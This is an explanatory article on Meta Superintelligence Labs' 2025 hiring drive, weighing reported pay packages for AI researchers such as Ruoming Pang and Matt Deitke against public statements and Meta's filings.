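# Meta Superintelligence Labs' 2025 recruiting offers and the reported $100 million-plus pay packages

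## Meta's 2025 hiring drive and what a pay package contains

Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) is the division of Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, that develops the company's AI models. Meta announced it on 30 June 2025, after weeks of recruiting researchers from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other rivals. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke of $100 million signing bonuses. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* put some offers above $100 million for the first year, and repeated a report in the magazine WIRED of packages worth up to $300 million over four years. Other press reports gave figures of $200 million or more for the researchers Ruoming Pang and Matt Deitke, and as much as $1.5 billion for Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the AI startup Thinking Machines Lab. Meta and some of the people it hired disputed some of these sums, and nobody has published a contract.

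### Why Meta was hiring

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, the latest of its openly available language models. Goldman (2025), in *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble*, described the release as a perceived flop and listed complaints about a rushed launch, little transparency, possibly inflated test scores, and signs that Meta was falling behind open-source rivals such as China's DeepSeek. Meta was also losing staff. Joelle Pineau, who had run its long-standing research lab FAIR, had left. Three other researchers had left to found a startup, and the engineer Boris Cherny had moved to Anthropic, where he created the coding tool Claude Code.

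Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began asking outsiders for advice, including Alexandr Wang, the co-founder of Scale AI, a company that labels the data on which AI developers train their models. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) retells the account the two men gave on a podcast in October 2026. They described a phone call of about 44 minutes in April 2025 and a long memo that Wang sent two days later. The memo's leading principle, as Zuckerberg remembered it, was "talent density", meaning that a small team would be enough if everyone on it was exceptionally good. Wang also advised being willing to start from scratch. This is a friendly account, given eighteen months later by the people with the most reason to make the plan look deliberate. But it does explain why the offers were so large, since a company that wants a few dozen people can spend on each of them what it would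 otherwise spread over hundreds. Pay was also small compared with the cost of computing. Meta's capital expenditure in 2025 was $72.2 billion, and a researcher's pay of $50 million a year would have equalled less than 0.1% of that.

Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting himself, and Axios reported that he met candidates at his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe. Goldman wrote that by 10 June Meta had reportedly made "seven-to-nine-figure" offers to dozens of researchers, and that some had accepted. That phrase could mean anything from $1 million to just under $1 billion. A venture capitalist posted that he had heard of three cases in which Meta lost the candidate to OpenAI or Anthropic despite the money it offered.

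### The Scale AI deal

The largest sum of the summer was the price of Meta's 49% stake in Scale AI, not a pay package. Scale announced on 12 June 2025 that Meta was investing in the company and that Wang, then 28, was joining Meta. *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (O'Brien, 2025) gives the price in its headline. Other outlets, relying on unnamed sources, reported slightly higher figures. Weinberg's *Meta to Pay Nearly $15 Billion for Scale AI Stake* gives $14.8 billion, and Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) gives around $15 billion. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Scale, put the price at $14.35 billion. This is the best figure because the firm worked on the transaction, and it fits the valuation of just over $29 billion that the firm gave for the whole company.

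Meta's money went to Scale's owners, not to Wang alone. Bloomberg's *Meta Taps Scale’s `AI Whisperer’ Wang to Speed AI Turnaround* (2025) came close to treating it as the price of hiring him, describing Wang himself as what Meta was buying. Wilson Sonsini wrote that Scale would distribute the proceeds to its shareholders and to staff with vested equity, and Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal* described the payment as a dividend. Venture investors who would never work for Meta also received a share. Bloomberg estimated Wang's own cash and equity in the deal at more than $5 billion, which reflects a founder's holding in a company he helped start in 2016.

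Meta received almost half of a business, without voting rights, whereas a pay package buys only future work. Meta may well have paid more for the stake than it would have without Wang, but neither company has published a breakdown of the price, and Meta has not disclosed what it pays Wang as an employee.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google had already made similar deals, each hiring the leaders of a startup (Inflection, Adept and Character.AI) and paying for a licence or a similar arrangement instead of buying the company. Goldman noted that antitrust regulators find such deals harder to block than acquisitions. Axios expected only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees to move to Meta.

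Zuckerberg announced MSL to staff in a memo on 30 June. Goldman (2025) obtained the text for *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*. MSL combined Meta's existing teams for foundation models and AI products, along with FAIR, and added a new lab, later called TBD Lab, to build the next generation of models. Wang became chief AI officer, and Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub, joined to lead products and applied research. The memo also named 11 researchers who had come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Goldman wrote of "rumored $100 million compensation offers" to OpenAI staff, and there was little firmer evidence of them that day.

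### What a package contains

In a report on its British workforce, Meta (2026) lists base salary, a cash bonus and equity in the company as the ordinary parts of its pay. A recruit may also get a signing bonus, which is money for joining, usually paid in cash soon after the start date.

The equity normally takes the form of restricted stock units (RSUs). Each unit is a promise of one Meta share. The unit vests, and the share becomes the employee's own, once the employee has met set conditions, usually just staying in the job. Meta's units generally vest over four years, according to its *Proxy Statement* (2026), which goes to shareholders before the annual meeting. Anyone who leaves normally loses their unvested stock. When Dina Powell McCormick resigned from Meta's board in December 2025, Meta cancelled all 2,037 of her unvested units.

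Some contracts add performance conditions, under which stock vests only if the employee, the team or the share price reaches a target. Total compensation is the sum of salary, bonuses and stock over a stated period. The headline figure in news reports is usually the largest version of that sum, which includes all the years and assumes every condition is met.

A hypothetical example shows how much these numbers can differ. Suppose Meta offers a researcher $200 million over four years: $2 million in salary, an $18 million signing bonus and $180 million in stock, a quarter of which vests at the end of each year. The offer has no performance conditions, and the researcher can leave without repaying the bonus.

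| What the number counts | Amount |
|---|---|
| Headline value over four years | $200 million |
| Average per year | $50 million |
| First year: salary, signing bonus and vested stock | $63.5 million |
| Each later year | $45.5 million |
| Signing bonus alone | $18 million |
| Salary alone, per year | $0.5 million |
| Kept by someone who leaves after one year, share price down 30% | $50 million |
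| Kept by someone who stays four years, share price down 30% throughout | $146 million |

Someone who leaves after one year at the original share price keeps $63.5 million, made up of $500,000 in salary, the $18 million bonus and $45 million in stock. If the share price has fallen by 30%, the stock is worth $31.5 million and the total drops to $50 million. Someone who stays four years at the lower price receives $126 million in stock instead of $180 million, for a total of $146 million. Performance conditions could also reduce the total. If $60 million of the stock depended on a target that the team missed, four years at the original price would yield $140 million.

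So a newspaper, a friend of the researcher and Meta could all describe the same contract truthfully, even if the newspaper reports a $200 million package, the friend says the researcher makes about $50 million a year, and Meta denies ever having offered a $100 million signing bonus.

Meta's shares have fallen by much more than 30% in recent years. According to the company's *Proxy Statement*, $100 invested in them at the end of 2020 was worth $123 at the end of 2021 but only $44 at the end of 2022, a drop of 64% in a year. By the end of 2025 it was worth $243.

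Rises in the share price also distort reported pay. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had reported pay of $22.0 million in 2025, but $66.6 million of his stock vested that year. The official table counts new stock at its price on the day of the award, while the vesting figure counts shares from earlier awards at their price when they vested. Meta valued Bosworth's March 2023 award at $21.5 million. At the end of 2025, the five-sixteenths of it that had not yet vested was worth $22.4 million.

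The official method would also count all $180 million of the invented researcher's stock in the first year, bringing that year's total to $198.5 million, and show $500,000 for each year after that.

### What Meta ordinarily pays

Public pay figures for research staff below the executive level are rough. Lutz (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam*, gave top base salaries of $440,000 for research engineers and $480,000 for software engineers, before bonuses and stock, which could double or triple the total. Research scientists earned from $305,000 a year in mid-level roles to $581,000 in senior ones, with a median of around $400,000. Lutz named no source for these ranges, did not say whether the scientists' figures included stock, and disclosed that Fortune had used generative AI to write the first draft and had an editor check it. The figures are plausible, since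 the median is close to the one Meta reports for its whole workforce, but they are only a guide.

Meta's filings give firmer pay figures. In *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water*, written during the hiring drive, Gerut compared Altman's $100 million figure with Meta's latest filing at the time, which covered 2024. The median employee earned $417,400 that year, and Javier Olivan, the chief operating officer, was the highest-paid of the top executives at $25.5 million. The April 2026 *Proxy Statement* covers 2025, the year of the drive.

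| Total annual compensation | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median employee | $417,400 | $388,200 |
| Javier Olivan, chief operating officer | $25.7 million | $24.5 million |
| Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer | $23.6 million | $22.0 million |
| Christopher Cox, chief product officer | $23.6 million | $21.7 million |
| Susan Li, chief financial officer | $23.6 million | $20.1 million |
| Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | $27.2 million | $25.1 million |

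Olivan's 2024 figure is slightly higher here than in Gerut's article because Meta originally left out a retirement contribution of about $182,000, an error it corrected in 2026. Zuckerberg's total is larger, but it consists of a $1 salary plus security costs and private flights, so Olivan's total is the better benchmark for pay.

Gerut noted that none of these executives had received $100 million in any of the previous three years. That is true by the official measure, but it compares one year's pay with sums that often cover several. Four years at Olivan's 2024 rate come to about $102 million, so a researcher paid $100 million over four years would have earned roughly as much as the chief operating officer. That is startling for someone who manages few people or none, but it is within the range of what Meta already paid. The hypothetical $200 million package would pay twice Olivan's rate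 and about 120 times the median. Nothing in the table is comparable to a $100 million signing bonus in cash.

### Why the contracts stay out of Meta's filings

US securities rules require a listed company to itemise the pay of its chief executive, its chief financial officer and its three other highest-paid executive officers. The rules define executive officers as people who run a principal business unit or function, or who make policy for the whole company. A researcher normally does neither, and could earn ten times as much as Olivan without appearing in the table. The 2026 table lists only the five executives above, so it includes neither Wang nor any researchers.

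Executives' awards become public quickly by comparison. Gerut (2026) reported that Meta made new awards to five of its most senior executives in March 2026 and disclosed them in securities filings that same month.

Meta publishes only totals for employees other than its named executives. At the end of 2025 these employees held 115.1 million unvested units, worth about $76 billion at the closing price. The stock in the invented package would have made up about 0.24% of that. Share-based compensation rose by $3.7 billion, from $16.7 billion in 2024 to $20.4 billion in 2025, according to the company data on edgar.tools, but that increase covers the whole workforce and doesn't show the recruits separately. In its 2025 results, Meta named employee pay as the second-largest cause of the growth in costs it expected for 2026. It mentioned AI hires and a full year of expenses for people who had joined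 in 2025, but gave no figure for MSL.

Meta's median employee pay is no help in working out what the summer's recruits earned, because a median depends only on the person in the middle. It would have been the same if the hundred best-paid people at Meta had earned ten times as much. Meta picked its median employee from its staff on 31 October 2025, after the summer's recruits had arrived, and the median was still $29,200 lower than the year before.

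## Altman's $100 million claim and the public replies

Meta's filings do not disclose what its recruits earn, so the public figures come from people's statements. Sam Altman, whose staff Meta was trying to hire, made the $100 million figure famous. Meta's executives disputed his account without offering a figure of their own.

### What Altman said

Altman made the claim on *Uncapped*, his brother Jack's podcast, in an episode released on 17 June 2025. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *$100M AI Signing Bonuses*, checked the recording because so many outlets were repeating the figure as fact. At 22 minutes and 35 seconds, Altman says that Meta had started making "giant offers to a lot of people on our team" and adds, "You know, like $100M signing bonuses, more than that comp per year." He then called it crazy and was pleased that, up to then, "none of our best people have decided to take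 them up on that", as quoted by Shibu (2025) in *Meta Is Trying to Poach OpenAI Employees With ‘Giant’ $100 Million Offers*.

Altman claimed that Meta had offered a lot of people $100 million signing bonuses and even more in annual pay, and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. He didn't name anyone or say how many offers there were, whether the money was cash or stock, or whether a recruit who left early would have to repay it.

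Altman's wording is ambiguous in places. "Like" could mean "roughly" or be a verbal habit. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (2025) described bonuses "as high as" $100 million, while a New York Times article that Siegler quotes described bonuses that "top" that figure. It is also unclear whether "a lot of people" got offers of $100 million, or whether many got large offers and a few got that much.

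The value of the offers depends most on what Altman meant by his words about annual pay. AFP, in *Meta fails to poach OpenAI staff with $100M bonuses* (2025), took them to mean salaries of more than $100 million a year. If the signing bonus were added to that, a package would be worth over $500 million across four years. Siegler thought Altman more likely meant that the bonus and annual pay together came to more than $100 million, in which case the package could be worth a fifth as much.

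Altman was in a good position to hear about the offers, since a researcher who wants a raise has reason to tell the boss what a rival is offering. But the researcher also has reason to exaggerate. The Decoder (2025), an AI news site, thought it unclear whether Altman had heard the figure inside OpenAI or was just trying to disrupt Meta's recruiting by pushing the company to offer more.

Altman stood to gain from a high number. A candidate who believes that others were offered $100 million may feel insulted by $20 million. Someone on X suggested that this was Altman's purpose, and Lucas Beyer, a researcher who was leaving OpenAI for Meta, replied that it was "a brilliant move". Siegler pointed out that the number could also cause resentment among Meta's existing employees. A high number also made OpenAI look good. Altman told his brother that people stayed because they thought OpenAI had a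 much better chance of reaching superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, and this explanation sounded more convincing if they had turned down more money.

But the claim also went against Altman's interests, since his own researchers could now ask for more money, so it is less likely that he invented the figure. It seems more plausible that the figure was an exaggerated or garbled version of a real offer.

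### What the press had already reported

A week earlier, on 10 June, the New York Times had reported packages of seven to nine figures, citing unnamed sources. That range already included Altman's $100 million. His new claim was that this sum was a signing bonus, with more to come every year.

Named sources gave much lower figures. *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem* (Goldman, 2025), published five days before the podcast, quoted Deedy Das of the investment firm Menlo Ventures, who had heard from several people Zuckerberg tried to recruit. Das said Zuckerberg was phoning candidates with offers of at least $2 million a year. In a later post, Das wrote that Zuckerberg was negotiating more than $10 million a year in "cold hard liquid money" for people at the big AI labs. This second-hand figure comes to more than $40 million over four years. One AI researcher told Goldman that $2 million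 was "not outrageous at all" and probably low for specialists in training large language models.

Erik Meijer, a former senior director of engineering at Meta, said that AI companies watch each other's pay closely and that their average pay is very similar. If so, a $100 million offer would have been far outside the normal range even for this group, whose salaries Goldman put in the high six or low seven figures.

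### Bosworth's two replies

Meta did not immediately respond when CNN (2025) asked about Altman's remarks. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said on CNBC on 20 June that OpenAI was countering Meta's offers. His reply implied that Meta had made offers, and suggested that they were large, since OpenAI had little reason to counter small ones. It also suggested a less flattering reason why people had stayed at OpenAI, which may have paid them more to do so.

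Bosworth was blunter at a company-wide meeting on 26 June, which leaked the same day. Asked about the bonuses, he said "Sam is just being dishonest here", according to The Verge's *Meta says it’s winning the talent war with OpenAI*. WIRED later printed a longer version, reproduced in Siegler's *Meta's 'Godfather' Offer*, in which Bosworth also says "it's just a lie", that Meta is filling "a small number of leadership roles", and that "those people do command a premium".

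| | Altman, 17 June | Bosworth, 26 June |
|---|---|---|
| How many people | "a lot of people on our team" | "a very, very small number of people", for senior leadership roles |
| Form | Signing bonuses, plus annual pay | Not a signing bonus but "all these different things" |
| Size | $100 million, and more than that per year | Gave no figure |
| Results | None of OpenAI's best people had accepted | Meta was succeeding in hiring from OpenAI, which was countering the offers |

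Bosworth complained that Altman was "suggesting that we're doing this for every single person", but Altman had said "a lot of people". They still disagreed about the number, which Bosworth called "very, very small", but by less than his complaint implied.

Bosworth was clear that the offers were not signing bonuses, but he did not say how large they were. His phrase "all these different things" presumably means some mixture of salary, bonus and stock. He disputed Altman's description of the offers without saying that Meta never made them. His complaint that Altman was leaving out "what the actual terms of the offer are" only makes sense if there was an offer. If Meta had never put together a $100 million package for anyone, he could easily have said so.

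Bosworth's silence isn't an admission. As Siegler noted, disclosing individual pay would probably have broken Meta's personnel rules. Bosworth was also talking to thousands of colleagues on far lower pay, so he had good reason to make the packages sound rare.

Some reports overstated what Bosworth said. Shibu (2025), in *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*, wrote that he had called Altman dishonest for claiming that Meta offered nine-figure compensation packages. Bosworth had disputed how common the offers were and what form they took, not whether Meta made them. Bort and Temkin (2025), in *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers*, kept that distinction and thought that about $100 million over four years was conceivable for a very senior leader.

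### Beyer's denial

Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai had set up OpenAI's Zurich office in late 2024, after OpenAI hired them from Google DeepMind. On 26 June, the day of the Meta meeting, Beyer confirmed on X that all three were joining Meta. He added, "no, we did not get 100M sign-on, that's fake news." He declined to tell Bort and Temkin anything more.

Beyer's denial is good evidence about himself, Kolesnikov and Zhai. He knew his own contract and gave his name, and the other two could have contradicted him. He did have some reason to play the money down, since he was new and wouldn't want colleagues to think he had come for a fortune, and Siegler found the denials from recruits "a bit coordinated". But a flat lie about a signing bonus would have been risky, because two other people would have had to go along with it.

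Beyer denied only that he got a $100 million signing bonus. He didn't say what the three would earn in total, so his post would be true whether each of them got $5 million or got $100 million in stock over four years. Gerut took him to be denying "that level of compensation," which goes beyond what Beyer wrote.

Beyer also couldn't know what Meta had offered everyone else. Altman hadn't mentioned the Zurich researchers, and he said OpenAI's best people had turned Meta down. The largest offers may well have gone to people who never joined, which three recruits' contracts can't rule out. Bort and Temkin wrote that "no one is really getting" a $100 million signing bonus, but for anyone outside the Zurich group, that conclusion depends on Bosworth's account.

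### Later accounts from Meta and OpenAI

In *Inside Zuckerberg's AI Playbook*, a July interview for the technology publication The Information, Jessica Lessin (2025) asked Zuckerberg whether reports of packages of $100 million or $200 million were accurate. He replied that "a lot of the specifics that have been reported aren't accurate by themselves", and then said that the market was very hot. He didn't say which specifics were wrong, or whether the true figures were higher or lower.

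He then defended the spending, saying that a company putting hundreds of billions of dollars into computing should "do whatever it takes" to get the "50 or 70" top researchers it needs, and that the cost of recruiting them was "still quite small compared to the overall investment". That argument suggests the pay was unusually high, and it holds even at the figures he was disputing. Seventy people at $200 million each over four years would cost $14 billion, or $3.5 billion a year. That is less than 3% of the $130 billion to $145 billion in capital expenditure that Witman reports Meta expects in 2026.

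Zuckerberg also complained that coverage of the money had overshadowed other reasons for joining. He said recruits were asking for "the fewest number of people reporting to me and the most GPUs", the chips used to train AI models. He wanted the smallest group that could "fit the whole thing in their head". This is close to the "talent density" principle that he and Wang described in October 2026, so they were not simply inventing a strategy in hindsight.

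Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave the company's side on a podcast with the journalist Ashlee Vance. Roytburg (2025), in *Inside Silicon Valley’s ‘soup wars’*, reported in December that Chen said Meta had tried to recruit half of his direct reports and all of them had said no. Zuckerberg had also cooked soup and delivered it to researchers he wanted to hire. Chen would know whether his direct reports had stayed, but if he counted only people who still worked for him, he would have left out anyone who had gone to Meta. He attributed the refusals to belief in OpenAI, though Bosworth's remarks about counter-offers suggest that money may have helped.

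Chen also said that Meta had $10 billion to spend on talent. Divided among Zuckerberg's 50 to 70 researchers, that would be between $143 million and $200 million each. This closely matches the press reports but doesn't independently confirm them, since Chen works for a rival and had read the same news as everyone else. Roytburg also doesn't say where the $10 billion figure comes from or what period it covers.

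Wang gave his first interview about the new lab in May 2026. The description of Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026) lists, in the host's words, "the incredible pay packages Meta has been handing out" among the topics, but gives no sum. Zuckerberg and Wang discussed the lab's creation again in October in *Muse Wonder*, an episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026). Its introduction mentions a "complete talent reboot", but the only amount it gives is the more than $100 billion that Meta committed to computing. Wang recalled that Susan Li, the chief financial officer, had repeatedly warned him that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

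### Altman's claims one by one

Bosworth said that the offers took another form, Beyer denied receiving a $100 million signing bonus, and none of the other named witnesses confirmed one. The closest support is a late-June report by The Information, quoted by Siegler, in which a researcher's friends described eight-figure cash signing bonuses ($10 million to $99 million) plus eight figures in stock every year. For example, a $30 million bonus and $20 million a year in stock would total $110 million over four years, and someone repeating that offer secondhand could easily call it a "$100 million signing bonus". The Wall Street Journal had written on 22 June of $100 million "packages", which fits such an offer better than Altman's wording does. Altman was probably roughly right about the size of the largest offers but wrong that the whole amount was a signing bonus.

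Altman's claim of more than $100 million in pay per year has the least support if he meant every year. WIRED reported packages of up to $300 million over four years, the highest of the early figures, and even those paid more than $100 million only in the first year. His remark hardly makes sense unless it describes a first year with a lot of money up front.

Meta did approach a lot of people. The New York Times reported in late June that the company had contacted more than 45 OpenAI researchers that month. According to two unnamed sources, some of them received formal offers, and at least one offer was as high as $100 million. That is consistent with Meta making many large offers but only a few of that size. Altman later gave a description closer to Bosworth's, when Fortune (2025) quoted him in August describing "crazy intense comp for a very small number of people right now". He was talking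 about the AI industry in general, so this wasn't quite a retraction.

Altman had said that "so far" none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers. By mid-July Meta had hired at least ten OpenAI researchers: the three from Zurich, Trapit Bansal, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao, Hongyu Ren, Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung. Bansal was known for work on reasoning models, and Wei had worked on OpenAI's o3 model. When Yu, Bi, Zhao and Ren left, the OpenAI engineer Cheng Lu called it a "huge loss" in a post that he later deleted. Nobody can strictly disprove Altman's claim, because he decides who the "best people" are, but he did soften it. In a memo to staff that WIRED obtained, he wrote that Meta had "gotten a few great people for sure", but insisted that it had missed its first choices and "had to go quite far down their list".

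## Packages reported by the press: the $300 million offers, Ruoming Pang and Matt Deitke

Altman and Bosworth argued about Meta's offers in general terms and under their own names, but the figures for particular offers came from anonymous sources. Four outlets published the main figures between 19 June and 31 July 2025.

| Report | Sources, as described | Offer | Average per year | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
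| Newcomer, 19 June | Two sources | From $8 million over four years to $20 million a year | $2 million to $20 million | Not reported |
| WIRED, about 1 July | Multiple sources with direct knowledge | Up to $300 million over four years | Up to $75 million | Apparently not |
| Bloomberg, 7 July (Pang) | People with knowledge of the matter | Tens of millions a year | Tens of millions | Yes |
| Bloomberg, 9 July (Pang) | People with knowledge of the matter | More than $200 million over several years | More than $50 million, if over four years | Yes |
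| New York Times, 31 July (Deitke, first offer) | Two people with knowledge of the talks | About $125 million over four years | $31 million | No |
| New York Times, 31 July (Deitke, second offer) | The same two people | About $250 million over four years | $62.5 million | Yes |

### WIRED's $300 million offers

WIRED's report came out a few days after Bosworth told staff that Altman was being dishonest. According to The Decoder's summary, Meta had made at least ten of the $300 million offers to OpenAI employees, mainly for leadership roles in the new lab. The offers included more than $100 million in the first year, with that year's stock vesting immediately.

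The immediate vesting is the most unusual detail, since Meta's stock normally vests over four years. Unless the contract lets Meta claim the money back, first-year stock that vests immediately is very close to a signing bonus paid in shares. A researcher could easily have described such an offer to Altman as a $100 million signing bonus, though Bosworth could also have denied that it was one.

Because the offers were reported as "up to" $300 million, one of the ten could have reached that amount while the other nine were worth much less.

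Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the report false. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an article from the training company DeepLearning.AI, quotes him as saying that the size and structure of the packages had been "misrepresented all over the place". Bosworth had disputed only the form and number of the offers, and his account of a premium for a few leaders fits WIRED's report quite well, since ten people are very few at a company with almost 79,000 employees. Stone also disputed the size of the offers, but he gave no figure, so his statement could be true whether the highest package was $250 million or $30 million. His denial was therefore partial, and he had good reason to lower the expectations of future candidates.

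It seems that nobody had accepted a $300 million offer when WIRED published its report. heise online's *Meta courts OpenAI employees* interprets the report as saying that none of the people with such an offer had moved. The DeepLearning.AI article cites the same report but describes Zuckerberg as hiring executives for as much as $300 million. heise online's reading is more plausible, because WIRED described offers and quoted people who still worked at OpenAI. One of them said the sum was "about how much it would take for me to go work at Meta". Others doubted that they would have as much influence at Meta.

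Refusals may also be overrepresented in WIRED's reporting because its sources heard much more about the failed offers than about the successful ones. People who turn down such an offer can tell their colleagues about it, but those who accept have a new employer who would probably rather they kept quiet.

### The lower offers

Dotan (2025) reported much smaller sums two weeks before WIRED, in the Newcomer newsletter article *AI Talent Wars Bring Unprecedented Pay Packages as Meta Throws Down*. Meta was offering people with experience building generative AI models between $8 million over four years and $20 million a year, largely in stock. The low end is $2 million a year, which the investor Deedy Das had also heard. The high end would be $80 million over four years, about a quarter of WIRED's maximum.

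Some of these offers weren't high for the field. According to heise online, the Financial Times put typical pay for AI engineers at $3 million to $7 million a year, with some key people earning $10 million. A researcher already in that range would have had little reason to move for $2 million.

Dotan and WIRED can both be right, because Dotan described offers to experienced model builders in general and WIRED described offers mainly for leaders. Meta also raised its bids over the summer. The New York Times reported that Zuckerberg had started contacting people in April and offered "larger and larger sums", and three people familiar with the process told the paper that initial offers to engineers were around the mid-tens of millions of dollars. Most candidates were probably offered an amount in or near Dotan's range, and a $300 million offer would have been exceptional even in this hiring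 drive.

Besides money, Meta promised some candidates 30,000 GPUs for their research, according to one of the people who spoke to the Times. This fits Zuckerberg's remark that recruits were asking for as many GPUs as possible.

### Ruoming Pang

The press linked a large figure to a named recruit, Ruoming Pang, who took the job. He ran Apple's foundation models team, about 100 people who built the language models behind the AI features on Apple's devices. On 7 July, Gurman (2025) reported for Bloomberg in *Apple loses its top AI models executive to Meta’s hiring spree* that Meta had offered him "tens of millions of dollars per year". Meta declined to comment to Bloomberg but confirmed the hire that day.

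Two days later, Gurman and his colleague Riley Griffin reported that the package was worth more than $200 million over several years. In the opening of their article, which The Japan Times carried, their sources also said the package was in line with those of Meta's other major hires.

The two figures are consistent, though the second is much larger, because the first report gave the annual rate and the second gave the total value. A package of $200 million comes to about $67 million a year over three years, $50 million over four or $40 million over five, all of which are tens of millions a year.

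According to Bloomberg, as quoted in 9to5Mac's *Meta offered Apple’s head of foundation models more than $200M*, these packages consisted of a base salary, a signing bonus and Meta shares, with the shares as the largest part. The salary and signing bonus were often "significant cash payments", and Meta might pay a larger signing bonus to someone who had to give up valuable stock in a startup.

According to TipRanks' summary of the report, much of the money depended on meeting performance targets and staying for years. It's unclear what the targets were. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Is Reportedly Paying an Apple Engineer Over $200 Million*, took them to be targets for Meta's share price, while a later summary of reporting by The Information mentions only "certain milestones". The difference could be worth a lot of money, because an award that depends on a price target may pay nothing if the stock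 misses it, while ordinary shares lose value only in proportion to the price.

Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) describes the packages as heavy in stock options, whose value could "largely evaporate" if Meta's share price fell. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it has no immediate value when the market price is lower. Bloomberg instead wrote of shares, which would still be worth something. Bloomberg had spoken to people who knew the terms, so its description is better.

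Bloomberg described money that recruits earn by staying, which is hard to reconcile with WIRED's description of stock that vested immediately. A single contract could contain both, with the first year's shares vesting immediately and the rest later. Meta may also have offered different terms to different people.

Apple didn't try to match the offer, which Bloomberg said far exceeded the pay of Apple's leaders other than Tim Cook, the chief executive. 9to5Mac changed this to say that the package exceeded Cook's pay too. Cook received $74.6 million in 2024. At that rate, he would receive $298 million over four years, and Pang, at $200 million over the same period, would have earned about two-thirds as much.

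Other outlets got the form of the pay wrong. Sohail, in *Meta’s Secret Of Successfully Hiring Apple’s AI Models Executive*, credited Bloomberg with reporting a "$200 million signing bonus", then listed the signing bonus as one of three parts of the package. The summary of TweakTown's *Meta paid an insane $200 million signing bonus* includes Pang's salary and stock options in the bonus, which makes no sense. Sohail also wrote that Lucas Beyer had "yet to receive" the $100 million signing bonus that Meta had promised him, as if Beyer had complained about late payment. Beyer had said that he didn't get one.

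Pang left Meta for OpenAI in mid-February 2026, after about seven months. The Information first reported the move on 25 February, citing an OpenAI spokesperson. Pang had been overseeing AI infrastructure at MSL, and OpenAI had been recruiting him aggressively for months, according to TelecomLive's *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple’s models team*.

Coverage of Pang's move to OpenAI repeated the $200 million figure, even in headlines such as Observer's *Ruoming Pang, Meta’s $200M Superintelligence Hire, Jumps to OpenAI*, but no outlet appears to have reported what he had received from Meta by then or what he forfeited. He almost certainly didn't collect the full $200 million, because the package covered several years and he stayed about seven months. If Meta had paid it in equal monthly instalments over four years, he would have received about $29 million. If his stock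 vested once a year, he left before the first vesting date with only his salary and whatever he could keep of the signing bonus. If he had terms like those in WIRED's report, he could have kept far more. OpenAI may also have compensated him for some of the loss.

### Matt Deitke

The New York Times gave the fullest account of a negotiation. Climateer Investing's *A.I. Researchers Are Negotiating $250 Million Pay Packages* (2025) reproduces much of the article. Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had left a doctoral programme, worked at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and co-founded a startup, Vercept. Meta offered him around $125 million in stock and cash over four years, but he turned it down because he wanted to stay with his startup. Zuckerberg then met him in person, and Meta doubled the offer to around $250 million over four years, with "potentially up to $100 million" of it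 in the first year. Deitke accepted after consulting his peers, some of whom urged him to take it.

A Meta spokeswoman declined to comment to the Times, and Deitke didn't respond. He had already announced in a post on 21 July that he had joined MSL the week before. IBTimes UK's *AI Whiz Kid Turned Down $125 Million From Meta* reproduces the post, which confirms that he accepted an offer but not how much it was worth.

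The Times's account is still better evidence than a lone number. Its two sources knew about the talks and described two offers, each with a sum, a period and an outcome. A garbled rumour rarely includes that much detail. But Deitke had discussed the offer with many people, and the Times didn't say whether its sources had seen the contract or only heard about it. The first-year figure is the least certain part, because "potentially" and "up to" suggest conditions he might not meet.

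Meta's silence on the figure reported for Deitke is also weak evidence that it is accurate, because the company disputed another figure. When Axios asked about recruits' pay a week later, Meta declined to comment in general, but Stone disputed the reported offer to Andrew Tulloch.

If Deitke did get $100 million in the first year, $150 million would remain for the other three years, or $50 million a year. Based on Bloomberg's explanation of signing bonuses, the first payment may have been so large partly because he was giving up a founder's stake in Vercept.

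Deitke's package fits less well with Bosworth's claim that the premium was for leaders. Pang had run a large team at Apple, while Deitke was in his twenties, and Axios describes his job at Meta simply as AI researcher. But Bosworth spoke on 26 June, several weeks before Deitke joined, and Meta may have become more generous in between.

The Times article also exaggerates when it describes AI pay as rising "into the hundreds of millions of dollars a year". None of the packages it reports pays that much. The largest, Deitke's, reaches at most $100 million in a single year.

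### Jiahui Yu and the $100 million rumour

Yu, who had led OpenAI's Perception team, joined Meta on 27 June 2025 and left in August 2026. By then, rumours had linked him to a $100 million package, although nobody had reported what Meta offered him.

The rumour probably grew out of articles that placed a general figure next to a particular person. Bloomberg's report of Yu's hiring, which Fortune (2025) carried, mentions multi-million-dollar pay in the industry but gives no sum for him. WIRED's report then put first-year pay above $100 million for at least ten OpenAI staff, and readers could guess that Yu was among them. On 9 July, *Jiahui Yu Becomes Key Meta Prize in AI Talent War* (Moreau, 2025) described him as one of seven recruits from OpenAI and, in the same sentence, mentioned packages of up to $300 million over four years. Moreau didn't write that Yu got that much, but a hurried reader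 could easily think so.

According to heise online's reading of WIRED, nobody who received a $300 million offer had joined Meta. If that reading is correct, Yu can't have received one, because he had already joined. He could still have received $100 million over four years, but there is no evidence that he did.

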